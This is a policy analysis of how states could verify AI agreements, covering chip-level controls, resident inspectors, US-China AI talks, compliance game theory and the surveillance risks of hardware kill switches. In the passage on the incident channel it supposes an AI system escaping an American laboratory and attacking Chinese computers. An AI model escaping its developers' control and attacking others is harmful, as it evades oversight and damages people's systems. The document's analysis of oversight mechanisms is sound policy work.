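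Some acceleration is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. More testing may not settle this soon, because the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure, according to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It makes sense both to prepare for automation in 2028 and to start building tools that would be useful only if it came in 2032.

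### How long a new chip takes to matter

Features built into chips take the longest to develop. Designers have to freeze a chip's design well before the factory can make it in large numbers, because engineers still have to produce test chips, find faults and fix them. A security feature that misses the freeze by a month has to wait for the next generation of chips.

The new chips then have to become a large share of the world's computing power. If the total grows 2.5-fold a year, the chips that existed at the start make up 1/2.5 of the total after one year, or 40 percent. After *T* years they make up 2.5^(−*T*), so the share with the new feature is

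1 − 2.5^(−*T*)

That gives 60 percent after one year and 84 percent after two. The growth rate comes from an Epoch AI estimate, reported by Bogaart and colleagues, that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Total computing power grows at the same rate only if that trend stays steady for long enough. The formula also assumes that every new chip has the feature and that nobody scraps old chips. The next table shows how much the result depends on growth.

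| Yearly growth in total compute | Share with the feature after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 60% | 84% | 97% |
| 1.5-fold | 33% | 56% | 80% |
| 1.25-fold | 20% | 36% | 59% |

An agreement could itself slow turnover in the stock of chips. If states capped chip production to limit the race, fewer new chips would be added, and older chips would remain a larger share of the total for longer.

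The old chips also don't disappear when their share falls. Suppose state B has 500,000 H100-equivalents when the new feature arrives, and its total grows 2.5-fold a year. Two years later it has about 3.1 million, and 84 percent of them have the feature. The other 16 percent are the original 500,000, which can still finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about six days. By then, better algorithms would let B do more with them.

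State A would therefore need another way to watch the old chips. B could move them into a few buildings where inspectors lived, or scrap them. The new feature would still be valuable, because inspectors would have to watch only 500,000 chips closely instead of 3.1 million.

Countries can also differ widely from the world average. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 percent of the world's computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. A feature that only American designers added would spread quickly through American data centres, but much more slowly through Chinese ones if export controls kept American chips out and Huawei didn't include the feature.

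### What engineers are building now

Amodo's pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips combines network taps with re-running samples of work. Amodo is also working on power analysis and on ways to wipe a chip's memory. A reliable wipe could help show that no hidden model remains on a chip.

Lucid Computing's testbed uses racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded team attacks the monitoring equipment there and has technical authority over the test plan, so Lucid can't steer the team towards easy tests. The team also publishes the equipment's failures, which a company that sells or promotes a monitor has little reason to do.

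Amodo described both projects in 2026 as work in progress. The published results for verification methods come mainly from smaller experiments and include several failures, such as the forged chip statements and the training run that a monitor missed. These failures are useful now, while engineers can still change the designs.

Prototypes of FlexHEG, the programmable inspector beside each chip, are at an early stage too. Adapting hardware already on the chip may be quicker. Ansari points out that the H100 has counters for operations, memory use and traffic on its links. A manufacturer could add logic that stops the chip when a counter reaches a licensed maximum. But the counters are meant for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers this the weakest approach against an owner who wants to cheat. He suggests using counters first for domestic rules, where operators are more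 likely to cooperate, and developing sealed processors for stricter agreements.

Government support is limited. IFP reported in August that no organisation had a mandate to make sure verification tools could be deployed if governments needed them soon.

### Why estimates range from today to 2035

Harack and colleagues at Oxford find that states could verify many AI agreements today, some with existing hardware, and many more after a few years of targeted work. But most of the agreements they rate as verifiable today don't limit anyone's AI development. For example, states could pool resources for a shared project, where the members can see what the project does, or share AI chips, provided the state that sends them can tolerate the risk of misuse.

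They expect rules on data-centre computing to become verifiable only after five years of work. For detecting and responding to emergencies involving AI computing, the five-year rating is only "maybe". For AI weapons, it is "limited", because armies won't want inspectors examining the software in a drone.

Ansari is more cautious. He cites an estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop mechanisms built into chips. Those mechanisms would take another four years to become widespread enough. By the turnover formula, four years of 2.5-fold annual growth would put them in 97 percent of the world's computing power. A state willing to monitor the remaining chips by other means could therefore start sooner.

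The two assessments conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different hardware. Harack and colleagues rely mainly on devices added to data centres, while Ansari's longest estimates are for changes to the chips themselves. Both think states can't yet verify detailed limits on computing. They differ more on whether added devices would be secure enough against a state that owns the data centre, and nobody can answer that until capable attackers have tried to defeat the devices.

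The table assumes that serious work begins in January 2027.

| Tool | Time needed | When it could be ready |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, cameras and power cuts at the largest known sites | Months | During 2027 |
| A basic scheme with inspectors and existing chip features | About a year | Early 2028 |
| A secure processor attached to existing chips | Just under two years to design and test | Late 2028, before installation |
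| Added devices and a jointly checked data centre | Up to five years | By early 2032 |
| A feature built into new chips, on a fast schedule | Two years to production, then two to reach 84% | Early 2031 |
| The same feature, on the schedule Ansari cites | 18 months to four years, then four more | Mid-2032 to early 2035 |

If AI automates most of its own research in 2027 or 2028, states will have to rely on people and existing equipment. If it happens in 2032, devices added to data centres and, on the fast schedule, new chips could be ready. Work on the slower tools is therefore partly a bet that the shorter forecasts are wrong, or that governments will slow development before those forecasts come true.

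Ansari also sees a deadline that doesn't depend on AI forecasts. Building controls into chips is practical while a few firms make nearly all the chips, and he thinks that period may be over by the time the controls are developed. A mechanism that arrives in 2035 could work very well but be missing from chips made by new suppliers.

### What could start within months

Resident inspectors could check deliveries, count chips and watch technicians install cables. Suppose a state sent 20 inspectors to each of its rival's 50 largest data centres, at $300,000 per inspector a year. It would need 1,000 people and $300 million a year. That is little money compared with AI spending, but finding 1,000 people who know data centres and whom both governments will admit could take longer than a few months. The bigger problem for the host would be the loss of secrecy.

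Cameras could reduce the number of inspectors needed. They can show that nobody has opened a sealed server, moved a rack or connected a new cable, but not what the chips are calculating. The inspecting state would also have to check that the host wasn't playing old footage. The footage would reveal the building's layout and its staff's movements, though the host could limit this by pointing the cameras only at doors, seals and cables.

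Evaluators inside the companies could see much more. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to giving an outside team ongoing access like that of employees (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The team would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei compares this to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. He wants governments to require the same of other leading AI companies.

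METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic give some idea of how useful such access could be. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it publicly differed from the company in thinking it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. An outsider with only public information could hardly have made that judgement.

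The same visit showed the method's limits. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and say where redactions mattered, but Anthropic removed details that it said could speed up other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR for part of the argument. That may be acceptable to the American public, but the Chinese government would have little reason to rely on an American organisation's account of an American company. If it sent its own evaluators, they would see the information that Anthropic redacted.

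Embedded evaluators are therefore better suited to a deal among American companies than to one between rival governments. They might work between rivals if each side's evaluators were allowed to answer only a few agreed questions, but people, unlike a sealed AI inspector, can't erase what they have seen.

Powering down data centres gives the clearest evidence, but it is very expensive. Assuming for illustration that an hour on an H100 is worth $2, switching off 500,000 of them would cost $24 million a day. In less than two weeks, the loss would exceed the yearly cost of the 1,000 inspectors. The full cost would be higher, because hospitals, businesses and researchers would lose AI services they depend on. Inspectors would still have to watch the sites, because the owners could restore power within hours.

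None of these measures would find a data centre that the other state had not declared. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to start preparing now to look for such sites, much as they already track nuclear material to help international inspectors. Agencies could start with the sources they have, but recruiting an informant inside a secret AI project might take years.

A crude agreement could still give engineers time to finish better tools. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risks, if researchers used the time to make the models safer. The same delay could let technicians attach secure processors to existing chips. States would have to plan the move to better tools from the start, though, because a temporary deal that relied on idle data centres would become more expensive every month.

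### How to build the tools faster

Automated research could speed up development of the tools as well as the AI they are meant to govern. AI systems can already help to write code, check designs and look for security flaws, but manufacturing chips would still take time. Suppose a device needs 12 months of design work and 18 months of manufacturing and physical testing. If AI made the design work ten times as fast, the whole project would shrink from 30 months to just over 19.

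IFP proposes a programme to address several other causes of delay. It would centre on an AI Verification Consortium led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main body for testing AI. The consortium would decide which claims the tools should prove and by when, give grants to engineers, and keep diplomats informed about what is possible. This would mainly reduce the time engineers spend guessing what governments want and asking companies for access.

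A charity could run the consortium alone, but IFP thinks government involvement would help bring rival companies together and give them confidence that someone will use the results. IFP also wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year. If much of that went to verification, it would be a large sum for such a small field, but the money would also have to cover CAISI's many other duties.

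Test sites would shorten the wait for hardware that few university teams can afford. IFP suggests that AI and cloud companies donate equipment, which engineers could share, tamper with and damage. A shared site would help less if dozens of teams had to queue for the same rack.

IFP also proposes two kinds of competition. One would offer small prizes for clear achievements, such as a faster cryptographic proof or a better way to recognise training from a chip's power use. Organisers would pay only for success and wouldn't have to provide hardware. These prizes suit problems that a judge can score, but favour teams with their own money and chips.

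The larger contest would imitate an agreement between rivals. Each team would receive a cluster using less than one megawatt, enough for up to about 1,000 H100s, and run real AI work on it. The teams would agree on mock limits and install monitoring equipment. They could then win prizes by breaking the limits without getting caught, or by proving that another team had cheated. The contest could reveal weaknesses within months that might otherwise appear only after governments had signed a treaty. But students and companies competing for a prize may not try the methods an intelligence agency would, such as bribing a technician or altering chips at the factory.

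The most ambitious proposal is a fully verifiable data centre. Parts that work separately can interfere with one another, leave gaps between them or slow the chips down, and engineers can find those problems only by running the whole system. IFP expects to need a series of pilots and wants intelligence agencies to attack them. A successful pilot would save time after an agreement, because builders could copy a complete design. But an agreement with China would also require Chinese engineers to examine the design, which could take as long as building it.

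Alongside the consortium, IFP wants DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to build complete prototypes, as its predecessor did for nuclear-test detection under Project Vela. The National Science Foundation would fund the underlying science. Running several programmes at once would cost more, but it would help keep the work on schedule if one approach failed.

None of these programmes would make new chips spread faster. Designers could instead add the necessary circuits before governments agree on how to use them. Tim Fist told the Center for Humane Technology that only a few companies would have to cooperate to spread a design change through the supply chain. If the world's computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year and designers began shipping such chips two years before an agreement, up to 84 percent of that computing power would have the circuits when governments signed.

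## Would better tools change what states agree to?

Verification circuits could be in most of the world's AI chips before any government decides to limit AI. They would lead to an agreement only if both states wanted one and neither would gain by cheating on it. Better detection helps deter cheating, but it cannot make a state want an agreement.

### When cheating does not pay

Suppose a state has signed an agreement. Compared with keeping its word, it gains *g* by cheating if nobody notices and loses *L* if the other side catches it. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating is worth (1 − *p*) × *g* − *p* × *L* on average. The state should comply when that is less than zero, which means

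*p* > *g* / (*g* + *L*)

A state that commits a minor breach, such as running slightly over a training limit, might gain 10 units if it goes undetected and lose 40 through reduced trade and retaliation if it is caught. It should then comply if the chance of detection is above 20 percent. If a successful bid for lasting dominance is worth 90 units and the other side can impose a loss of only 10, the chance of detection has to be above 90 percent to deter the attempt.

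A tool that raised the chance of detection from 50 to 80 percent would not change the state's choice in either example. The state would already avoid the minor breach at 50 percent and would still bid for dominance at 80. Raising the loss if caught from 10 to 90 would do more, because the chance of detection needed to deter the bid would fall from 90 to 50 percent. Detection and penalties can therefore partly replace each other, but only if the evidence arrives while the other side can still respond.

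### Both sides have to prefer restraint

Verification that is certain to catch cheating is still useless if one side would rather race. Suppose that winning an AI race is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a catastrophe leaves both sides with nothing. If there is no catastrophe, the leader has a 70 percent chance of winning. Joint restraint is worth 110 in total, less than the 120 from a safe race, because it delays useful AI. Each side's share of the 110 depends on the terms of the agreement.

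| Chance that a race ends in catastrophe | Value of racing to the leader | Value of racing to the follower | Total | Can a deal worth 110 satisfy both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72.2 | 41.8 | 114 | No |
| 10% | 68.4 | 39.6 | 108 | Yes, but only just |
| 20% | 60.8 | 35.2 | 96 | Yes, on many different terms |

The numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on what governments believe about the danger. If they put it at 5 percent, no deal is acceptable to both sides, however good the inspectors are. At 10 percent, a deal is possible, but the terms have to be almost exactly right. Both sides would accept a deal that gives the leader 70 and the follower 40, but if the leader gets 80 and the follower 30, the follower does better by racing.

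### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China agreed to start AI safety talks when their leaders met in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). CCTV News (2026) reported that the first conversation took place in September, at trade talks in New York between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng.

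President Xi then visited Washington, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese State Council calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (both quoted in ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, Institute for Security and Technology, 2026).

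The channel is modest but useful. If an AI system escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese computers, a quick warning could keep Beijing from mistaking the accident for an act of war. But Berkowitz (2026) found in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. Nearly two months later, officials still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

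The two governments had scheduled their next exchange for November. In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and he expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

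It is unclear whether the November exchange took place or, if it did, what it produced. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19, but Xinhua's readout of their meeting does not mention a session of the dialogue. Neither does Bessent's account of the trip in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Bessent did tell CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. In Xinhua's vaguer account, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, with no mention of weapons. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

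On the same day, Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He also told NBC that he and Xi both wanted at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports. These positions are compatible if by minimum guardrails he means hotlines and statements of principle, but they leave little room for a treaty that limits training.

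None of these public statements proposes a limit on how fast either country develops AI, so the dialogue has not yet reached the point where a lack of verification could hold up a deal.

### What Chinese officials and experts say

Chinese officials speak more warmly about AI cooperation than Trump does, but they are not specific either. In October, a Bloomberg reporter asked when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning referred the question to the responsible department, according to Beijing Daily (2026).

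Chinese officials mainly complain about being excluded. In November, when a reporter asked about an American agreement with nine other countries on AI supply chains, Mao replied that AI belongs to all of humanity, and that countries should not divide it along ideological lines or form closed circles, according to China News Service (2026). Earlier that month, He Lifeng had complained to Bessent about new American trade restrictions, Xinhua reported. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the chip rules again. The new rules also cover chips in data centres abroad that Chinese customers could rent.

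Diao Daming, a scholar at Renmin University, came close to the language of pacing when he told Chinese state radio that China and the United States both have the ability and the responsibility to manage the pace and direction of AI development (China Media Group, 2026, *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵*). He also explained "reciprocity", which the two presidents had adopted as a principle for the whole relationship. He said it means that one side cannot enjoy all the rights while the other bears all the duties. He was not discussing a limit on AI, but China could use the same principle to object to one that slowed it down while American companies kept the better chips.

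*共促全球人工智能健康有序发展*, a commentary from China Economic Net (2026), suggests topics for the dialogue, including risk assessment, misuse prevention and emergency response. It criticises technology and trade barriers for raising costs and reducing the room for cooperation. It does not propose limits on computing or ways to check them.

These sources are all official or state-run, so they show only what Beijing is willing to have published and can't establish what its negotiators would accept in private. The safest conclusion is that China wants AI talks, objects to the chip controls, and has not publicly offered to slow down.

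### The case that verification is the missing piece

The Institute for Progress, Amodo and the Oxford researchers led by Harack all want better tools, though they differ on how much is possible today. Vice President Vance, for example, fears that China might not pause, and the simple argument for better tools is that evidence of restraint would calm such fears.

A stronger argument is that precise tools make restraint more attractive. In the example above, a deal worth 110 fails when the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent, because racing is worth 114. Suppose the 110 comes from a crude agreement that switches off whole data centres. If better tools let both sides keep most ordinary AI services running, the deal might be worth 118, and there would be terms that satisfy both. Tools that protect secrets would also raise the deal's value.

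For the same reason, the absence of a proposal is weak evidence that governments don't want an agreement. Officials rarely push for a deal they think nobody can check. They may want a targeted limit only after engineers have shown that one is possible.

But the argument applies only when the two sides are already fairly close. If a government thinks a race carries almost no risk, or expects to win it easily, a somewhat less burdensome agreement will not persuade it. Trump's reported reason for resisting guardrails in September was American leadership, a concern that meters and cryptographic proofs would not address.

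### China, second place and leverage

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

The United States has received about seven times as much of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 as China has. If both countries froze their chip stocks, they would keep roughly that ratio, leaving China in second place. If they accepted equal caps at China's level, the United States would have to switch off about six-sevenths of its computing power. Verification could confirm compliance with either arrangement, but it can't make Beijing accept the ratio or Washington accept equal caps.

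The most obvious way to slow China's AI development is to restrict its access to chips, and a threat to do so could change the bargaining. In the example with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, the follower rejects a deal that gives it 30 and the leader 80, because racing is worth 39.6 to it. If chip restrictions cut its chance of winning from 30 to 10 percent, racing would be worth 25.2 and the follower would accept the deal.

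But the same throttling would raise the value of racing to the leader from 68.4 to 82.8, so the leader would no longer want the deal it had offered, which is worth 80 to it. The follower might reasonably suspect that the leader would take its concessions and throttle it anyway. The threat works better if throttling also hurts the leader. If lost sales and retaliation reduced the leader's payoff by 5, racing with throttling would be worth 77.8 to it, so it would prefer the deal. The threat would still be believable, because racing without throttling would be worth only 68.4.

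China could retaliate against throttling by restricting its supplies of rare earths, which are also in dispute. The threat of withholding chips may also be getting weaker. Bessent said that Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips China can buy with a licence, because China is trying to build its own. But he also thinks China is probably many years behind in making them, which would leave it vulnerable to wider restrictions on chipmaking tools or rented computing.

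An agreement won through leverage would still need verification. A threat of throttling might bring China to sign, but the United States would have to promise to stop throttling if China complied, and it would need some way to know whether China was complying.

### The case for democracies going first

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to start with countries that already trust each other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he restates a plan in which AI companies accept embedded evaluators, democratic governments work with industry to govern the pace of AI, and the United States seeks to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. He welcomes the incident channel but considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

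This approach has a big practical advantage because a government can enforce rules on its own companies without waiting for a treaty. It would also let American companies slow down without immediately losing their lead. If they developed AI at half their present speed and Chinese companies kept up theirs, the eight-month lead that IFP estimates would last 16 months. If export controls also slowed Chinese companies to three-quarters speed, it would last 32 months. Amodei's supporters can argue that this is enough time to make AI much safer, without any inspectors in China.

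The calculation assumes that the follower can't catch up by copying. American officials and companies already accuse Chinese developers of theft, and *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) lists mistrust among the obstacles to cooperation. A wrong estimate of the lead would also do more harm to a leader that had slowed down. If the lead were actually four months, a leader moving at half speed would lose it in eight.

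The plan's greatest problem is that its parts conflict. A club of democracies with export controls is close to what Mao called a closed circle, and it would keep China in second place, which Goldstein and Salib think China will refuse to accept. Amodei could reply that China has less reason to negotiate while it thinks it might win. That is possible, but then his plan also depends on leverage. He also runs one of the leading companies, so he has an interest in a plan that preserves the lead.

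### The case for a halt with crude checks

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is much more ambitious. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and prohibit research that could lead to superintelligence. Owners would have to move any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the training limit, so smaller clusters are not an urgent concern.

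MIRI thinks states could do this with existing methods, partly because the parties can switch off any chips they cannot monitor well enough.

Shared fear would also change the compliance condition. In the earlier example, a state gains 90 from a successful bid for dominance. If its leaders think that a secret superintelligence project has a 40 percent chance of success and a 60 percent chance of a disaster in which they lose 100, the bid is worth 0.4 × 90 − 0.6 × 100, or −24. They would not cheat even if nobody was watching. Verification would matter only for reassurance and for leaders who disagreed about the danger.

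The drafters acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist. Their argument is best read as a claim about what would happen if governments took the danger seriously, and that claim may well be right. But the proposed halt sets a limit so low that a cluster small enough to fit in a shipping container could break it, so hidden chips are a worse problem than in looser agreements. A halt with crude checks is therefore safe only if almost every government is afraid, or if inspectors can search very widely. The halt would also have to last until developers knew how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades, and governments may stop being afraid before then.

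### Which agreements are waiting for tools?

The disagreement becomes smaller once the possible agreements are separated. The table ranks them from the least demanding to the most.

| Agreement | Position in early December 2026 | How well states could check it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices of serious AI incidents | Agreed in September; triggers unclear | Hardly at all if a state stays silent, but many incidents become public | Interests: reluctance to admit failures |
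| Shared methods for testing models | Bessent expected an exchange | Each side can try the methods itself | Interests: tests reveal what a state fears |
| Human control of major military decisions | Agreed, by Bessent's account | Very poorly, because the software is secret | Tools, for anything beyond a statement |
| Limits on dangerous automated research | Neither side has publicly proposed them to the other | Poorly; nobody can yet show what inference is for | Both, with tools perhaps decisive |
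| A cap on training runs, such as 10^26 FLOP | Same | Partly, with resident inspectors; hidden clusters remain | Interests first, then tools |
| A cap on each country's chips | Same | Fairly well for large sites | Interests: the ratio between the two countries |
| A halt to superintelligence | A draft from MIRI, with no government behind it | Well at known sites, poorly for small hidden clusters | Interests, then hidden chips |

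Tools matter least for the entries at the top of the table. The incident channel needed no verification because a false report would do limited damage and each side benefits from being warned. Former American officials told Chow that the talks would also give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This gives the United States a good reason to attend, but it also gives China one to say little.

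The military understanding resembles the Biological Weapons Convention, which governments signed without any means of checking compliance. A statement of principle can still influence military planners who already dislike the idea of autonomous attacks, but it gives neither side much protection if the other changes its mind.

Better tools could make the most difference to limits on automated research. A ban on dangerous research that left other uses of AI alone would require each side to give up less than a cap on chips would, and it need not lock in the present ratio of computing power. But governments can't write such a rule with confidence while inspectors can't tell forbidden research from ordinary coding. Nobody proposes such a ban now, but diplomats might be able to discuss one if there were a convincing way to test samples of work inside a sealed facility.

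The main obstacle to chip caps and a halt at present is that governments don't want them. If a shock changed their minds, better tools would make these agreements safer, and a lack of such tools could delay a deal.

### How to tell who is right

As with past treaties, governments' actions will be better evidence of whether verification is holding up an agreement than their explanations. A useful test would be to ask each government exactly what evidence it would need before accepting a particular limit. If Washington and Beijing disagreed only about, say, detecting hidden data centres, and signed soon after a successful demonstration, the case that verification mattered would be strong. If a government kept adding requirements each time engineers met the last one, the real obstacle would be something other than verification.

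The new chip restrictions test whether pressure can get China to accept limits. Goldstein and Salib's view would gain support if China responded by offering reciprocal limits, then dropped the offer when the pressure eased. If China only protested and spent more on its own chips, throttling would look less promising. The Shenzhen meeting can't settle this, because three days is too short for a policy to change and neither leader proposed a limit there.

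To test Amodei's plan, democracies would have to slow their own AI companies first. Observers could then see whether their lead over China shrank faster than expected and whether China became more or less willing to talk. If the lead disappeared within months, the plan would be at risk of failing even if every company in those democracies complied.

MIRI's position is harder to test without an accident. After a frightening accident, governments might accept resident inspectors and power cuts at once, as MIRI's argument implies. If they instead agreed that AI was dangerous but refused a deal because the checks were too weak or too intrusive, that would support the case for building better tools.

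A smaller test may come sooner, in mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami, according to AsiaOne. They could name the officials who run the incident channel and define what counts as an incident, which requires no new technology. A harder test would be whether either country uses the channel to report an embarrassing failure of its own before the other finds out.

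## What harm could the tools do?

The case for building verification tools early depends on the work doing little harm, even if no agreement is ever reached. That is more plausible for a power meter than for a sealed processor that can read everything passing through an AI chip and switch the chip off. A laboratory prototype is harmless, but a government could later install the finished product for a purpose its designers would have opposed.

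### Control by whoever holds the keys

A government that restricts chip exports can refuse to sell more chips, but it can't stop the ones already abroad from running. Expiring licences would give it power over those chips for as long as they worked. It could demand trade concessions from a country that had bought 100,000 of them, and shut down that country's data centres by letting the licences lapse if the country refused.

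A government could also use licences against domestic companies, for example one whose chatbot criticised it. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that national licensing would give governments substantially more power over individual users. In their *Interim Report* on FlexHEG, the programmable inspector beside each chip, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) admit that governments could use FlexHEG for more efficient mass surveillance and control.

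They reply that the device belongs in data centres, not in phones or laptops, so it would be of limited use against ordinary political activity. That is only partly reassuring, because people now get news and advice from chatbots that run in those data centres. They also point out that a government could order cloud companies to watch their customers. But a company's staff can object, leak the order or challenge it in court, whereas a rule built into the hardware depends much less on their cooperation.

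Devices that only report are less dangerous. Aarne and Petrie note that such devices give no one new power to restrict others, and that a chip's user would know what each report proved and could refuse to provide it. A government could still punish users who refuse, but it would have to do so openly.

One proposed safeguard for devices that can block computing work is a permanent right to run anything on a small cluster with slow outside links. If the limit were 16 H100s, the cluster would have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each. A company could run many such clusters side by side, since answering questions requires little traffic between them. The safeguard would therefore make it hard to use the devices to censor a chatbot, or to stop a criminal from using a model to write malicious software.

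### A privileged part in every chip

FlexHEG's guarantee processor needs extensive access to the AI chip, and data centres around the world might use the same design. A spy who found a flaw in that design could perhaps steal model weights from many companies, and a saboteur could stop their chips all at once.

Petrie and colleagues propose a very simple processor with a public design, which would work without an internet connection and let the owner review whatever enters or leaves. They also expect it to improve security in some ways, because the enclosure would block many physical attacks and encryption would make it harder for employees to steal weights. A company that mainly fears theft by its own staff might be safer with the device.

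Rival governments would have more trouble fixing flaws, because they would have to approve each repair. If four of five governments must sign each update, a government exploiting a flaw needs only one ally to block the fix. The parties could accept fewer signatures in an emergency, but that would also make it easier to approve a malicious update.

Tools outside the chip carry risks too. A network tap could leak information, though the host can check it for leaks. An accurate list of data centres helps inspectors, but it would also help a state choose targets for sabotage, and the host can't take back the locations once a rival has them.

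### Nvidia and the back-door dispute

Suspicion about chip controls has already caused a dispute between China and Nvidia. In 2025 Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster was planning a bill to track exported chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location checks. On July 21, China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips might contain back doors, or hidden ways to gain access or control.

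Ten days later, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that its H20 chips could be tracked and turned off remotely, as Fortune (2025) reported. The regulator's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), cited the American calls for tracking. It said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were already mature, but gave no details of any flaw in the H20. Geopolitechs thinks the regulator got involved mainly because of the plans for location checks, so the plans caused trouble before any law required the checks.

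In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in English and Chinese, Nvidia denied that its GPUs contain any of these. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, the company also urged American policymakers to abandon hardware tracking. It compared building in an off-switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

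Nvidia's main historical example was the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip introduced by the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 1993 that let the government recover users' keys. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that a user could keep the encryption but defeat the key recovery. The chip used a 16-bit checksum to confirm that the recovery data was genuine, and a user could forge data that passed this check in about 65,000 random tries. A determined criminal could therefore have avoided the back door, while honest users would have borne its risk.

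Both sides had other motives. Nvidia wanted to sell chips in China and avoid new rules at home, while Beijing was promoting Chinese chips. Nvidia's denial could not settle the matter anyway, because Chinese engineers could not inspect the full design and a later firmware update might give some chips an off-switch.

Nvidia itself has since moved towards tracking. In August 2025 it distinguished optional software, controlled by the user, from controls built into hardware. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* described the Fleet Intelligence service that followed in December as optional. Within a year, Nvidia had said it would require foreign neoclouds to use the service. That requirement gives buyers a reason to doubt that optional features will stay optional, though the service is still not an off-switch.

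### Can export-control tools become neutral?

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends that a trusted third party run the servers that check chips' locations. This would avoid conflicts of interest, but the US Commerce Department would certify the operator, so China would be unlikely to consider it neutral. Trust has fallen further since then. In November 2026, China accused the US of using spying claims involving Nvidia as a pretext for a technological "blockade", according to AFP's *China says US using spy claims to justify technology 'blockade'*.

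Some of the technology could still serve a treaty. Timing a signal works the same way whoever runs the server, and each side could run its own. The keys are a bigger problem, because if a chip's identity depends on a secret key that Nvidia installed, China has to trust that Nvidia kept no copy and gave none to the American government. New chips could get their keys at a jointly monitored factory, but chips already in use would probably need added devices that both sides trusted.

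Location checks and logs are better candidates for reuse than off-switches because they can't shut down anything in the country that hosts them. Other countries hosted most of the seismic stations that the American Project Vela paid for, and those stations couldn't shut anything down either. The parties would also have to apply the same checks to American chips in America, which export controls were never meant to do.

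### When a weak system looks strong

A verification system can leave an honest state worse off if the state trusts it too much. Suppose state A thinks there is a 20 percent chance that state B is cheating, and A's equipment then reports no violation. If A believes the equipment catches 95 percent of cheating and never raises a false alarm, it will lower its estimate to about 1 percent. If the equipment actually catches only half of cheating, the chance is still about 11 percent. A may then cut back its intelligence work because it underestimates the risk by a factor of about nine.

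The mistake could erase much of the United States' lead. If the United States leads B by eight months and slows to half speed, a year of undetected full-speed work by B would cut that lead to two months. B would also be more likely to cheat once it knew about the weakness.

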